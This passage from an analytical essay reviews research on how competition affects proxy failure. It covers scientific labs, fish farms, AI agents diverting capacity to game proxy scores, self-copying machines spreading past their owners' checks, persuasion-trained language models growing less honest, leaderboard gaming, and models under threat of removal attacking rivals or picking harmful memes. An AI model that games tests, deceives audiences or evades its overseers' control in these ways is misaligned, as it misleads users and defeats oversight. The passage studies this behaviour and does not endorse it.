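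Publishing negative results would weaken this pressure. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) considers this remedy. By the formulas above, the most careless lab publishes 8.7 times as many papers as a lab with an effort of 75. If negative results counted as much as positive ones, it would publish only 1.6 times as many. The remaining advantage comes from careless studies being quicker.

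Replication also failed to stop the decline in effort. Smaldino and McElreath had labs repeat published studies, and whenever a finding failed to replicate, the original lab lost 100 times what the paper had earned. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, only more slowly. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and confirmed the main results. They also found a programming error that had kept labs from using the replication rates they inherited. In the corrected version, replications rise to nearly 100 percent of studies after about 730,000 steps, because careless replications are easy to publish. They then decline as careless new research becomes more rewarding.

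Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences, published over five decades. The average study had only a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and the figure did not improve over time despite repeated calls for larger samples. This is some evidence of selection, but researchers who knowingly cut corners to get ahead would produce the same pattern. Smaldino and McElreath expect both happen.

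Manheim cites this model as a case of accidental steering. The fit is loose because the harm doesn't depend on the labs crossing a threshold together. One careless lab already adds false findings to the journals, and the number of false findings grows in proportion to the number of such labs.

### A motive that partly holds selection back

The researchers in that model may want to find the truth, but this doesn't affect the outcome. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* lets such motives affect the outcome. Braganza's agents, typically 100, compete on a proxy but also care about the goal.

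Each agent has a *practice*, which the model represents as a direction. A practice at an angle θ of 0° aims entirely at the proxy, and one at an angle γ aims entirely at the goal. An agent that makes an effort e produces

proxy value = e cos θ and goal value = e cos(γ − θ).

The fidelity of the proxy, i = cos γ, is how much a unit of effort advances the goal when an agent aims it entirely at the proxy. Such effort is about 71 percent as useful as it could be when γ is 45°, useless at 90°, and harmful beyond 90°.

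Three more numbers describe the competition and the agents:

- *Competition*, c, is the share of agents who count as losers in each round. If c = 0.9, only the top 10 percent are safe.
- *Selection pressure*, p, governs how likely a loser is to drop out in a given round. A newcomer then takes its place and copies the practice of a randomly chosen winner, with small changes.
- The *intrinsic motive*, g, is how much an agent values a unit of the goal for its own sake.

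As competition increased, agents at first worked harder, because those near the cutoff wanted to get over it. When competition became intense, agents far below the cutoff gave up, especially those whose practices best served the goal. With γ at 45° and no intrinsic motive, performance on both the proxy and the goal peaked when about 60 percent of agents were losers. With γ at 90°, proxy performance still peaked at about that level, but goal performance peaked with much less competition, so anyone who judged the system by its proxy would have set competition too high.

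Practices also drifted toward the proxy. Their average angle started at 22.5°, halfway between the proxy and the goal, and shifted faster when competition was stronger. With an intrinsic motive of g = 1, however, the drift stopped before reaching the proxy, even in runs of 10,000 steps.

A simplified version of the model helps explain why. Let γ be 45°, let agents value a unit of the proxy and a unit of the goal equally, and let an effort of e cost them e²/10. (Braganza's agents care about their position relative to the cutoff instead.) If each agent makes the effort that suits it best, the results depend on its practice as follows:

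| Practice angle | Effort | Proxy value | Goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (all proxy) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 11.25° | 9.1 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 22.5° | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 45° (all goal) | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

Selection on the proxy settles at an angle of 11.25°. An agent that goes past that angle gets more of the proxy from each unit of effort, but puts in less effort because its work does less good. Agents who could choose their own practices would pick 22.5°, where they get the most satisfaction after costs. When Braganza let agents choose, the final angle roughly doubled.

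Braganza calls the end state of the drift *lock-in*. Every agent values the goal and knows how little they contribute to it, but competition keeps them all from contributing more. One of Braganza's examples is the journal impact factor, a citation score that universities still use to judge research despite widespread dissatisfaction with it.

The endpoint of the drift depended on the quality of the proxy and the strength of the motive. Competition and selection pressure mainly determined how soon practices reached it. The number of agents, which Braganza varied from 10 to 500, mostly affected the variation between runs. So in this model, adding rivals or intensifying competition does not worsen the final practices. Speed can still matter in practice, because a slower decline leaves more time to fix the proxy.

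The hopeful part of this result assumes that effort makes Braganza's agents less happy but does not reduce their chances of survival, so a motive that makes them work harder helps them survive. Many real competitors do not meet this assumption. For example, a firm that pays for cleaner production out of its profits has no such advantage.

### What rivals have that a lone optimizer lacks

When rivals are ranked against each other, the cutoff for survival moves with their output. A university that requires ten papers a year from each lab stops pressing once every lab publishes ten, but one that keeps closing the least productive tenth of its labs never stops, because there is always a bottom tenth. A single system built to produce as many papers as possible would also never stop, so endless pressure does not require rivals. But rivalry can create that pressure even when each lab's aim is modest,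 because a lab that would be content with ten papers must publish more whenever its rivals do if it wants to survive.

Rivals who hold back also lose their places to others who don't. This too can happen under one owner. An engineer could reproduce the decline of the 100 labs on a single computer with an *evolutionary algorithm*, a search method that copies and alters whichever candidates score best. Smaldino and McElreath's simulation is more or less such a program. Candidates that take more care disappear, just as careful labs disappear from the university, but the engineer can change the score or halt the program.

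In a market, nobody has that power by default. Braganza could set c to any level, but no firm decides how strong the competition in its industry is. A lone optimizer would be just as hard to stop if its owner had lost the off switch, but rivals can be that hard to stop even when every off switch works. If one of a thousand equal firms shuts down its system, it removes at most a thousandth of the pressure, and its customers go to the other 999.

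Scott Alexander's 2014 blog essay "Meditations on Moloch" describes many such situations, which he calls *multipolar traps*. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter that removes the waste costs $300 a month to run. An owner who turns off the filter saves $300 and loses $1. If every owner does this, each saves $300 and loses $1,000. Even owners who foresee this may be unable to prevent it, because an owner who keeps paying for a filter earns less than the neighbors and may go out of business. A single owner of all thousand farms would run every filter, since each one prevents $1,000 of damage for $300.

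### Losses with no faulty measure

The fish farm owners have conflicting interests. But in what Manheim calls coordination failure, agents get in each other's way although their goals are compatible or even identical. In Manheim's model, agents divide a fixed resource in proportion to their bids. Whatever an agent spends on bidding, it can no longer spend on using the resource.

Suppose two research teams want to cure the same disease, and a computing center divides its machine between them in proportion to the work each puts into its application. The whole machine is worth 10 units of progress to either team, and each unit of work on an application means one less unit of research. If each team assumes that the other would waste the machine, each does best by putting 2.5 units into its application. Each gets half the machine, as it would have if both had put in almost nothing, and together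 they lose 5 units of research. With ten teams, each puts in 0.9 units and the total loss rises to 9.

This failure has no counterpart with a single optimizer, because a team that had the machine to itself would have nobody to outbid. (Departments of one company can waste money in the same way, but then each department is an agent.) The failure also fits none of the four variants. Both teams could measure their progress perfectly and still lose the 5 units, because their mistake is about each other. Machine time, if treated as a proxy for progress, remains a good one, since a team with more of it gets more done. Coordination failure therefore requires more than one agent, but it is not a form of Goodhart's law, even though Manheim lists it alongside failures that are.

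The remedies therefore differ. Talking to each other might help the two teams, but a better measure of progress would not. Manheim adds that agents can exploit the mechanisms people set up for coordination, so talking works best if the teams really want the same thing.

### When selection acts on the objectives of AI systems

AI systems could pass on objectives much as labs and firms pass on practices. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition among companies and militaries would produce AI systems that deceive people and gain power. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, find this argument unconvincing as it stands, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. When people plan which systems to copy, as breeders do with dogs, selection need not favor selfish ones, so much depends on who or what decides which systems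 get copied.

If developers do the selecting, they have to rely on tests, which are proxies. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models whose "beliefs" each had a test score and a true value. Models that did better on the test left more copies. As the correlation between score and value rose from 0 to 1, the final share of deceptive beliefs, which score well but do harm, fell from 35 percent to zero. Stronger selection mostly made the population settle sooner, and the final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19 and 21 percent. This matches Braganza's finding that the proxy determines the outcome of selection and the pressure determines its speed, although in Eicher's simulation a single developer could be doing all the selecting.

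*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models selection through market prices. Profit-maximizing firms buy machines, and each machine's AI software divides its output between consumer goods and copies of itself. An efficient machine makes exactly one copy, enough to replace itself, but copying errors occasionally create a machine that makes slightly more than one. People still control the electricity, so they can unplug any machine.

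If buyers can see exactly what the software does, the economy can remain efficient. Machines that copy themselves too much sell for nothing, so firms have no reason to give them electricity. If buyers cannot tell machines apart, the excessive copiers get as much electricity as the others and spread. The only stable outcome is then for machines to make only machines. Ely and Szentes's main theorem is that this is also the only stable outcome when buyers observe the number of copies with an error, however small.

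Suppose the error is at most 0.1 in either direction, with large errors steadily rarer than small ones. A machine that makes 1.01 copies produces a suspicious reading only 0.5 percent of the time. Even if buyers destroy all its copies after such a reading, its line grows by a factor of 1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005 per generation, or about 140-fold over 1,000 generations. The theorem requires that errors close to the maximum be vanishingly rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the same machine would produce a suspicious reading 5 percent of the time, and its line would shrink by 4 percent per generation. The conclusion that any imperfection is fatal is therefore too strong, but the model shows that small deviations can be the hardest to stop.

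The rivals that matter in this model are the machines. If a single owner had all the machines and couldn't tell them apart, that owner would also give them equal power, and the excessive copiers would spread as they do among many firms. But the owner would see total consumption falling and could scrap the whole stock.

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) leaves the decision to the AI agents. The agents grow barley or hops, trade with each other to brew beer, send some of it to humans and invest the rest in expansion. New farms go to agents in proportion to their investment, and each new farm inherits its parent's "constitution", a short list of written principles. Generosity uses up resources an agent needs to grow, so the motive that helped Braganza's agents survive is a handicap here. An agent that keeps all its beer expands twice as fast as one that gives half away. If one farm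 in a hundred starts out selfish and everyone trades with everyone, selfish farms are the majority after seven generations.

Agents can resist by refusing to trade with those that don't share. But once everybody shares, an agent that drops this rule loses nothing, and selfish newcomers can then find partners. A second rule, to trade only with agents that enforce the first, can erode in the same way. Chassang proves that any finite series of such rules can erode, starting with the last one added. A rule can keep out rare mutants if it also requires partners to hold the same rule, because any agent that weakens it loses its trading partners.

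Chassang tested these rules in simulations of 100 farms run by GPT-6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI. Every agent began with an instruction to give humans at least half its beer, and revised its own constitution after each round. Over 100 rounds, humans received 14 percent of the beer with no trade rule, 22 percent with the simple rule and 27 percent with the self-referring one. Humans got hardly more beer under the self-referring rule than under the simple one because it blocked so many trades. In all three cases, their share had fallen to about 6 percent by the last 20 rounds.

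Chassang attributes the collapse of the strictest agents to their disadvantage as a minority, when they still give beer away but can find few partners. In a two-type version of the model with ten farms, where the strict agents give away half their beer and mutations are very rare, they would dominate the economy only 0.2 percent of the time in the long run. But with 100 farms, the chance that one selfish mutant takes over from them is about 4 in a billion billion, so the long-run average would emerge only after an extremely long time. The collapse within 100 rounds probably owes more to the high mutation rate, which Chassang chose to keep the simulations cheap. In each round, each farm had a 25 percent chance that the model would rewrite one of the farm's principles from scratch.

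"Pragmatic" agents lasted longer. They share their beer and shun outsiders only while they form a large enough majority. Otherwise they behave selfishly, giving humans nothing, until their numbers recover. Someone who owned all the farms could address this more simply by awarding new farms to the agents that share the most. The amount shared would then be a proxy as well, and agents might find ways to inflate it.

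## When more competitors mean less proxy failure

When selection acts on the objectives of AI systems, competition can favor the objectives that serve people least. But in some models where the objectives are fixed and competition affects only the systems' behavior, it makes proxy failure milder.

### Prices that reward useful work

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, describes an economy of many small firms, each of which hands its computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent divides the capacity A into useful work, a, and an unauthorized task, b, that raises a proxy score. In a software firm, the unauthorized task might be passing tests without delivering working software. The agent maximizes

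J = m × profit(a) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀),

where m is the share of its profit that the firm can expect to keep, ψ is the weight of the proxy score, and b₀ sets how quickly further diversion stops adding to the score. The owner knows the agent's objective but cannot control how it uses the capacity.

Output is proportional to L^ℓ a^γ, where L is the number of workers, a is the amount of useful AI work, and ℓ is the share of output paid as wages. Let ℓ = 0.6 and γ = 0.3. If one agent halves its useful work, its firm needs fewer workers, and the profit from one more unit of useful work rises by 19 percent. If every agent halves its useful work, all the firms need fewer workers at once. Because the number of workers in the economy is fixed, the wage falls by 19 percent, and the profit from one more unit of useful work rises by 62 percent. So the more capacity the agents divert from useful work, the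 more they give up by diverting another unit, an effect Pinter calls *price discipline*.

The effect can be modest. When capacity and undiverted output are both 1, b₀ = 0.1, ψ = 0.105 and there is no risk of a wider loss, the agents divert 20 percent of their capacity, compared with 23 percent if the wage could not fall. If ψ were 0.03 or lower, they would divert nothing, so an agent can have a misaligned objective without acting on it.

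Prices discipline the agent only because it cares about profit as well as the score. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives no weight to what its proxy omits, so it would ignore the change in prices. The agent's objective also has to stay fixed. In Ely and Szentes's model, selection changes the objective, and the market ends up with machines that make only machines.

### A shared risk that weakens the discipline

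In the full model, diversion also endangers everyone. If the agents divert a total of X, a common loss occurs with probability q = 1 − e^(−ξX), where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. The loss leaves only a fraction ρ of everyone's income, so

m = 1 − q + ρq.

The loss reduces profit but not the proxy score. For example, an agent that has passed its tests keeps the credit even if the firm later loses its income. As a result, agents who expect more diversion also expect useful work to pay less, so they divert more themselves. Pinter calls this *aggregate-risk feedback*. It would disappear if the loss reduced the score and the profit in the same proportion.

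The feedback can create three equilibria where there would otherwise be only one. In an example of Pinter's, a common loss would destroy 99 percent of output. If agents expect little diversion, the chance of a loss is 14 percent, useful work pays well, and they divert about 3 percent of their capacity. If they expect a lot, a loss is almost certain, profit hardly matters, and they divert 87 percent. Both expectations are self-fulfilling. The third equilibrium, at 35 percent, is unstable because a slightly higher expectation leads to still more diversion and a slightly lower one to less.

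The agents have the same objectives in the good outcome and the bad one. A developer who tested one agent in an economy where the others diverted little could correctly conclude that it diverts 3 percent and still be wrong about what it would do if the others diverted more.

Competition among the owners also does some harm. Each owner decides how much AI capacity to install while taking wages and the common risk as given. When they all expand, wages rise, useful work becomes less profitable, and total diversion rises. In one of Pinter's examples, each owner installs 1 unit of capacity, although 0.86 would be best for people. The result can reverse with two industries. If device makers expand, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which can draw enough software agents back to useful work to reduce total diversion.

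### Many small agents or a few large controllers

Pinter then divides the firms into N equal groups and gives each group a single controller, as might happen if many firms relied on the same AI provider. A controller has a share α = 1/N of the economy and maximizes the sum of its clients' expected profits and proxy scores. Total capacity stays the same, so the comparison isolates the number of decision-makers. If all the controllers behave alike and divert some capacity, they settle where

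ψ/(b₀ + b) = m(γY/a) × [1 − ℓα + α(1 − ℓ)ea/γ].

The left side is the gain in score from a little more diversion, and the right side is the resulting loss in expected profit. Y is output, and e is the proportional fall in m for each extra unit of diversion. For very small agents, α is practically zero, so the bracket equals 1.

The term −ℓα is the *wage-bill effect*. A small agent takes the wage as given, so it counts all the output its firm loses through diversion. A controller of the whole economy takes into account that wages fall with output. With ℓ = 0.6, workers bear 60 percent of the lost output and the controller's clients bear only 40 percent, so the controller loses less from diversion. Society gains nothing from this, because the money firms save on wages comes from workers.

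The other term, α(1 − ℓ)ea/γ, is *risk internalization*. A large controller's diversion noticeably endangers the profits of all its clients, so it has a reason to divert less, whereas a small agent ignores its own negligible contribution to the common risk.

The two terms add up to

α[(1 − ℓ)ea/γ − ℓ].

At a given allocation of capacity, α affects the size of this sum but not its sign. A large controller has more reason than small agents to do useful work only if

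ea > γℓ/(1 − ℓ),

which is 0.45 when ℓ = 0.6 and γ = 0.3. In other words, diverting another 1 percent of the useful capacity would have to reduce the share of income that firms expect to keep by more than 0.45 percent. Pinter's appendix derives the same threshold for whether concentrating control lowers diversion, as long as the equilibrium changes smoothly. Along such a path the direction cannot reverse partway, because at the threshold the two effects cancel for every value of α.

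The running example shows both directions. In the second row, a common loss destroys half of all income and ξ = 2.

| Share of capacity diverted | Many small agents | Two controllers | One controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No common risk | 20% | 29% | 46% |
| Diversion raises a common risk | 26% | 22% | 17% |

Splitting one controller into many small agents cuts diversion by more than half when there is no common risk, but increases it by about half when there is one. The risk has to be severe to cause this increase. In the second row, the chance of a loss is 40 percent with small agents and 29 percent with one controller.

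It is not known which row is closer to reality. Pinter's parameter values come from language models' assessments, not from data on what AI agents do. Four models (one version each of GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini) gave three assessments apiece of an imaginary economy of 10,000 software firms. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1 and 7 percent of capacity, with a 0.1 to 1.3 percent chance of a common loss. Pinter points out that the low diversion is largely an input, because the models were asked how much agents would divert if there were no common risk.

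For this exercise Pinter set ℓ to 0.6 and γ to 0.1, which puts the threshold at 0.15. In all twelve central assessments ea is below 0.04, so larger controllers would divert more. But the language models also supplied 36 scenarios, and in the two most dangerous, where the chance of a loss is 68 and 83 percent, ea is about 0.69 and 0.32, so larger controllers would divert less. Deciding whether to break up a large AI provider on these grounds therefore requires an estimate of the common risk first.

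### Two providers with opposite biases

Competition can also restrain AI providers that give biased advice. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) consider a user who consults AI models from several providers before making a decision. Each provider wants to influence that decision, and none shares the user's goal.

Their main condition concerns the *convex hull* of the providers' utility functions, which is the set of all weighted averages of those functions. The user's utility u must lie in it or close to it. More exactly, there must be weights wᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

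|Σ wᵢUᵢ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the world, where Uᵢ is provider i's utility and ε is a small error. Opposite biases can satisfy this condition because they cancel in the average.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models made by drug companies. Suppose half the patients need drug A and half need drug B, and the right drug is worth 1 to the doctor and the wrong one 0. The maker of A values the patients' health as the doctor does, but also gains 1 when the doctor prescribes A and loses 1 when the doctor prescribes B. The maker of B has the opposite bias, so the average of the two companies' utilities equals the doctor's.

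If only the maker of A offers a model, the maker earns the most by having it recommend A to everyone. The maker then earns an average of 1.5 per patient, compared with 1 for honest advice, and half the patients get the wrong drug.

Now suppose both companies offer a model and the doctor uses whichever gives better results. If the better one is right for only a fraction x of the patients, the companies' average payoffs add up to 2x, because their biases cancel. That is less than 2, so at least one company's payoff is below 1. That company would gain by offering an honest model, because the doctor would switch to it and the company's payoff would rise to 1. The only stable outcome is therefore that the doctor gets honest advice. The general proof is similar and shows that in any equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned provider.

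The companies in this example care about what the doctor prescribes. They want to be chosen only because it lets them replace a rival's advice with advice they prefer.

Two opposed sources can leave a decision-maker no better off if they ignore each other. Collina and colleagues give an example in which a judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. A prosecutor wants a conviction, a defense attorney wants an acquittal, and their utilities sum to the judge's. If each acts as though the judge heard nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway, and the defense reports all innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as by convicting everyone, although full information would give 2. If the prosecutor and defense attorney respond to each other,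 the judge gets 2 in every equilibrium.

### When all the providers lean the same way

Suppose instead that both companies profit from drug A. Every weighted average of their utilities is then biased toward A, so the condition fails. Both can recommend A to everyone and earn 1.5, and neither gains by becoming honest. Two hundred such companies could do the same. Though every company prefers this dishonest equilibrium, honest advice from all of them would also be an equilibrium, because the doctor would abandon any model that became worse than the others.

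A partly shared bias does limited damage. If the companies have opposite biases plus a common preference for A worth 0.1, ε is 0.1 and the doctor loses at most 0.2 compared with honest advice.

More providers help if they add different biases. In simulations with up to six providers, the user's worst equilibrium tended to improve as the market grew, and in most cases much of the gain came from adding the second provider. Collina and colleagues also tested whether weighted averages can approximate a user's preferences, using 100 versions of a prompt that asked a language model to rate movies. Measured against average human ratings, the best weighted average of the 100 had a squared error about 71 percent lower than the best single version. A simple average did worse than the best single version, so the choice of weights matters. In the theory, competition has the same effect whatever the weights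 are, so the providers do not need to know them.

Biases might also differ by accident. If every developer aims for the user's goal and misses at random, the errors tend to cancel. Collina and colleagues prove that enough providers will then satisfy the condition, provided the developers' errors are independent. With ten possible actions, ten states of the world and an error of at most 0.1, their formula gives 415 providers for 95 percent confidence. This bound is cautious, and fewer may be enough.

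Evidence suggests that different language models' errors are not independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical correlation for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15 percent, compared with 67 percent if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers.

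These are factual mistakes, which providers can share even when their motives differ. For example, two drug companies whose models misjudge the same side effect may still want to sell different drugs. The correlations therefore weaken the argument from random errors more than the argument from opposed commercial interests.

A market with many users adds another difficulty. In a follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), Collina and colleagues distinguish providers that can adapt their model to each user from providers that must offer everyone the same one. A version of the convex-hull condition protects every user when providers can adapt their models. Without that ability, a provider may withhold information from everyone because it dislikes what some users would do with it, and there can be equilibria, even under the same condition, in which users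 learn essentially nothing from the models. Adding even one user can remove a guarantee that the others had.

All these guarantees assume that users can judge how well each model serves them. If a doctor chose by benchmark scores instead, the companies would have a reason to raise those scores, and the doctor would pass over an honest model with a lower score. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they idealize users by assuming that users draw correct conclusions from the models' outputs and use the models optimally.

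### Which failures these markets restrain

Both models mainly concern adversarial Goodhart, because the AI agent's or provider's goal differs from the owner's or user's. The random-error version of Collina and colleagues' result also bears on regressional Goodhart, because independent errors partly cancel. Pinter's common risk resembles the extremal case of the eleven factories, where nobody controlled the total. One large controller takes more of the damage into account, as a single owner of the factories would. But neither model helps when everyone's proxy fails in the same untested conditions or everyone makes the same causal mistake.

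Price discipline also has a limit in an AI-run economy. It pulls agents away from a proxy score and toward profit, which Pinter treats as what the owner really wants. If profit is a poor proxy for what people need, stronger discipline makes the agents pursue that proxy more closely. Braganza's competitors are in this position because they drift toward whatever proxy decides their survival.

The number of actors alone therefore doesn't predict whether proxy failure will increase or decrease. In Pinter's model, the effect of adding controllers depends on how dangerous diversion is to everyone. In Collina and colleagues' model, two providers can be enough if their biases offset each other, but hundreds that share a bias may leave the user no better off than one would.

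## What experiments with AI systems can and cannot separate

Pinter could change the number of controllers while holding total capacity fixed because the economy was a set of equations. The equivalent experiment with real AI systems would train the same model on the same proxy with the same effort, once with rivals and once without. The closest experiments all change something else as well, which makes their results hard to interpret. Models sometimes game their grading without rivals, so a competing system that misbehaves might have done the same alone.

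### Two drafts from one model

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over audiences and found that the models usually became less honest. They attribute this to market competition, and their title refers to Scott Alexander's essay on multipolar traps.

The experiments used two open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in three simulated markets: sales, elections, and social media. The models wrote pitches for products listed on Amazon, statements for congressional candidates, and posts about news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

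For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages and each audience member picked one. In *rejection fine-tuning*, El and Zou trained the model to reproduce the message that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict what the audience members thought of the two messages. They compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new cases per market.

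GPT-4o checked the messages for misbehavior. Some of its five probes were narrow. "Disinformation" meant any number that was not in the source, and "populism" meant charged phrases such as "take back." These are the shares of messages that each probe flagged, with the result of rejection fine-tuning before that of text feedback:

| Probe | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, trained | Llama, untrained | Llama, trained |
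|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43%, 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41%, 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97%, 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41%, 6.41% |
| Elections: populism | 26.69% | 30.01%, 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45%, 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97%, 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64%, 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69%, 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24%, 1.37% |

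The paper mostly reports relative changes, which can make small differences look large. Llama's misrepresentation rose by 14 percent with text feedback, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran each probe three times, and in two of those runs the rate was the same before and after training. The evidence for an increase in Qwen's social-media disinformation is much stronger. The count rose from 17 posts to 49, with similar results in all three runs.

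Llama's social-media disinformation fell, even though its posts became more popular. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, 7 of the 20 rates fell. Misrepresentation and populism rose for both models, both training methods and both audiences. The rates of social-media disinformation ranged from 1.7 to 7.8 percent before training, but after text feedback they were all between 4.8 and 5.7 percent, which suggests that the audience's taste matters a great deal. Perhaps the audiences like a certain amount of numerical detail, and training moved each model toward that amount from above or below.

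Some figures in the abstract do not belong together. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the second from Llama with text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning increased misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent. For elections, the abstract takes a 4.9 percent gain in votes from Llama with text feedback, and 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populism from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 percent. The social-media figures do all come from one model and one method. (A "6.3 percent increase in sales" means that the audience chose the trained model's pitch 56.3 percent of the time, against 50 percent for a tie.)

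Matching the figures correctly weakens the sales example but not the elections one, since Llama with text feedback produced 26.2 percent more disinformation. Qwen with rejection fine-tuning is a bigger problem for the idea that models trade honesty for better results. It sold practically no more than before, but the number of its pitches containing misrepresentations rose from about 9 to 15.

The gains in persuasion carried over to people. In 925 choices between product descriptions, participants preferred the trained Llama's version 56.2 percent of the time.

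These results may not be an effect of competition, because the model competed only with itself during training. It wrote both messages, no second seller learned from losing, and its instructions did not mention another seller. The procedure amounts to picking the better of two drafts and training on it. The training would have been almost the same if the audience had scored each draft separately from 1 to 10 and El and Zou had kept the one with the higher score, but that would not normally be called a market. The study has no condition without rivalry to compare with, so its results are about optimizing for an audience's approval, which one system can do alone.

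El and Zou call it competition because sellers, candidates and influencers compete for audiences in real life. That gives them a reason to train models in this way, while the public bears much of the harm from any deception. The audience also has to choose one message over another. Competition is a reasonable explanation for why a company might want such a model, but a monopolist that wanted to sell more could run the same training. El and Zou also warn of a race to the bottom, in which one seller's dishonesty would push others to follow. Their experiment could not have detected such a race because they never trained one model in response to another.

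### A leaderboard with real rivals

AI companies compete on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed data from 2 million of these contests and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model and published a score only for the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for images. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

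There is dispute over how much this kind of selection inflates the published scores. The paper puts the simulated gain at about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. These figures cannot both be right for the same spread of scores, since more versions should produce a larger gain. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which it said disappears as new votes come in.

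Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of their models. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the difference was within the margin of error. If the published margins are the usual 95 percent ones, identical models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But errors of that size benefit a company that tests many versions, because the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. An early score can therefore be noticeably inflated even if the inflation later disappears.

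LMArena also said that any company may test as many versions as the system has room for, and that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. But if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

Rivalry probably helps explain why companies test so many versions. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and Google was back in first place a day later. But a company without rivals that released the best of 27 versions would overestimate that version by as much as a company with rivals would. Rivalry changes who is harmed, because a company that submits one good model can rank below a company that submits many weaker ones. We can't learn from the data how many versions a company would test if it had no rivals, because every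 company in the data had them.

The study also includes an experiment without rivals, in which Singh and colleagues trained a model on different amounts of leaderboard data. When the share of this data rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test with similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that an AI judge grades ArenaHard, so the result may not apply to human voters. Even if it does not, the uneven gain occurred without competition between models.

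### Threats with and without rivals

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to varying rivalry alone. Four language models from different companies discussed the same tasks under two sets of instructions. One was for an ordinary debate. In the other, the researchers told the models that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform.

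With the second set, the models boasted and attacked each other more. In persuasive essays, their score for this behavior rose from 0.27 to 1.18, and the factual accuracy of their claims fell from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions with a definite answer, the behavior score rose only from 0.07 to 0.19, and the share of correct answers fell from 24 to 20 percent.

Increasing the group from four models to ten did not make this worse, and the behavior score was somewhat lower on all three kinds of task. But six of the ten models were not in the group of four, so the number of debaters was not the only change. The instructions also combined rivalry with a threat of removal, and nobody tested a lone model threatened with removal for failing to meet a fixed standard.

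*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested how a threat affected models that had no rivals. Ten language models chose memes to post on simulated social media, where they earned points called karma. Some of the memes were harmful, such as those with slurs or false claims about public figures. Each model played alone under ordinary conditions and under a threat that it could continue only if it reached a financial target. All ten also played together in a tournament where they could see each other's karma.

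On average, the models chose harmful memes 43 percent of the time when playing alone, 58 percent when playing alone under the threat, and 46 percent in the tournament. Every model chose them more often under the threat. Six models chose them more often in the tournament than when playing alone without the threat, and four chose them less often. A threat can therefore increase misbehavior with no competitor present, so it is risky to attribute the change in Ma and colleagues' debates to rivalry. The tournament doesn't isolate the effect of rivalry either, because it also penalized agents that posted to the same community in the same round.

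The harmful memes were a poor way to earn karma, since moderators removed 30 percent of them. The models apparently acted on a wrong prediction that offensive content would earn karma, so they did worse even on the proxy, karma itself.

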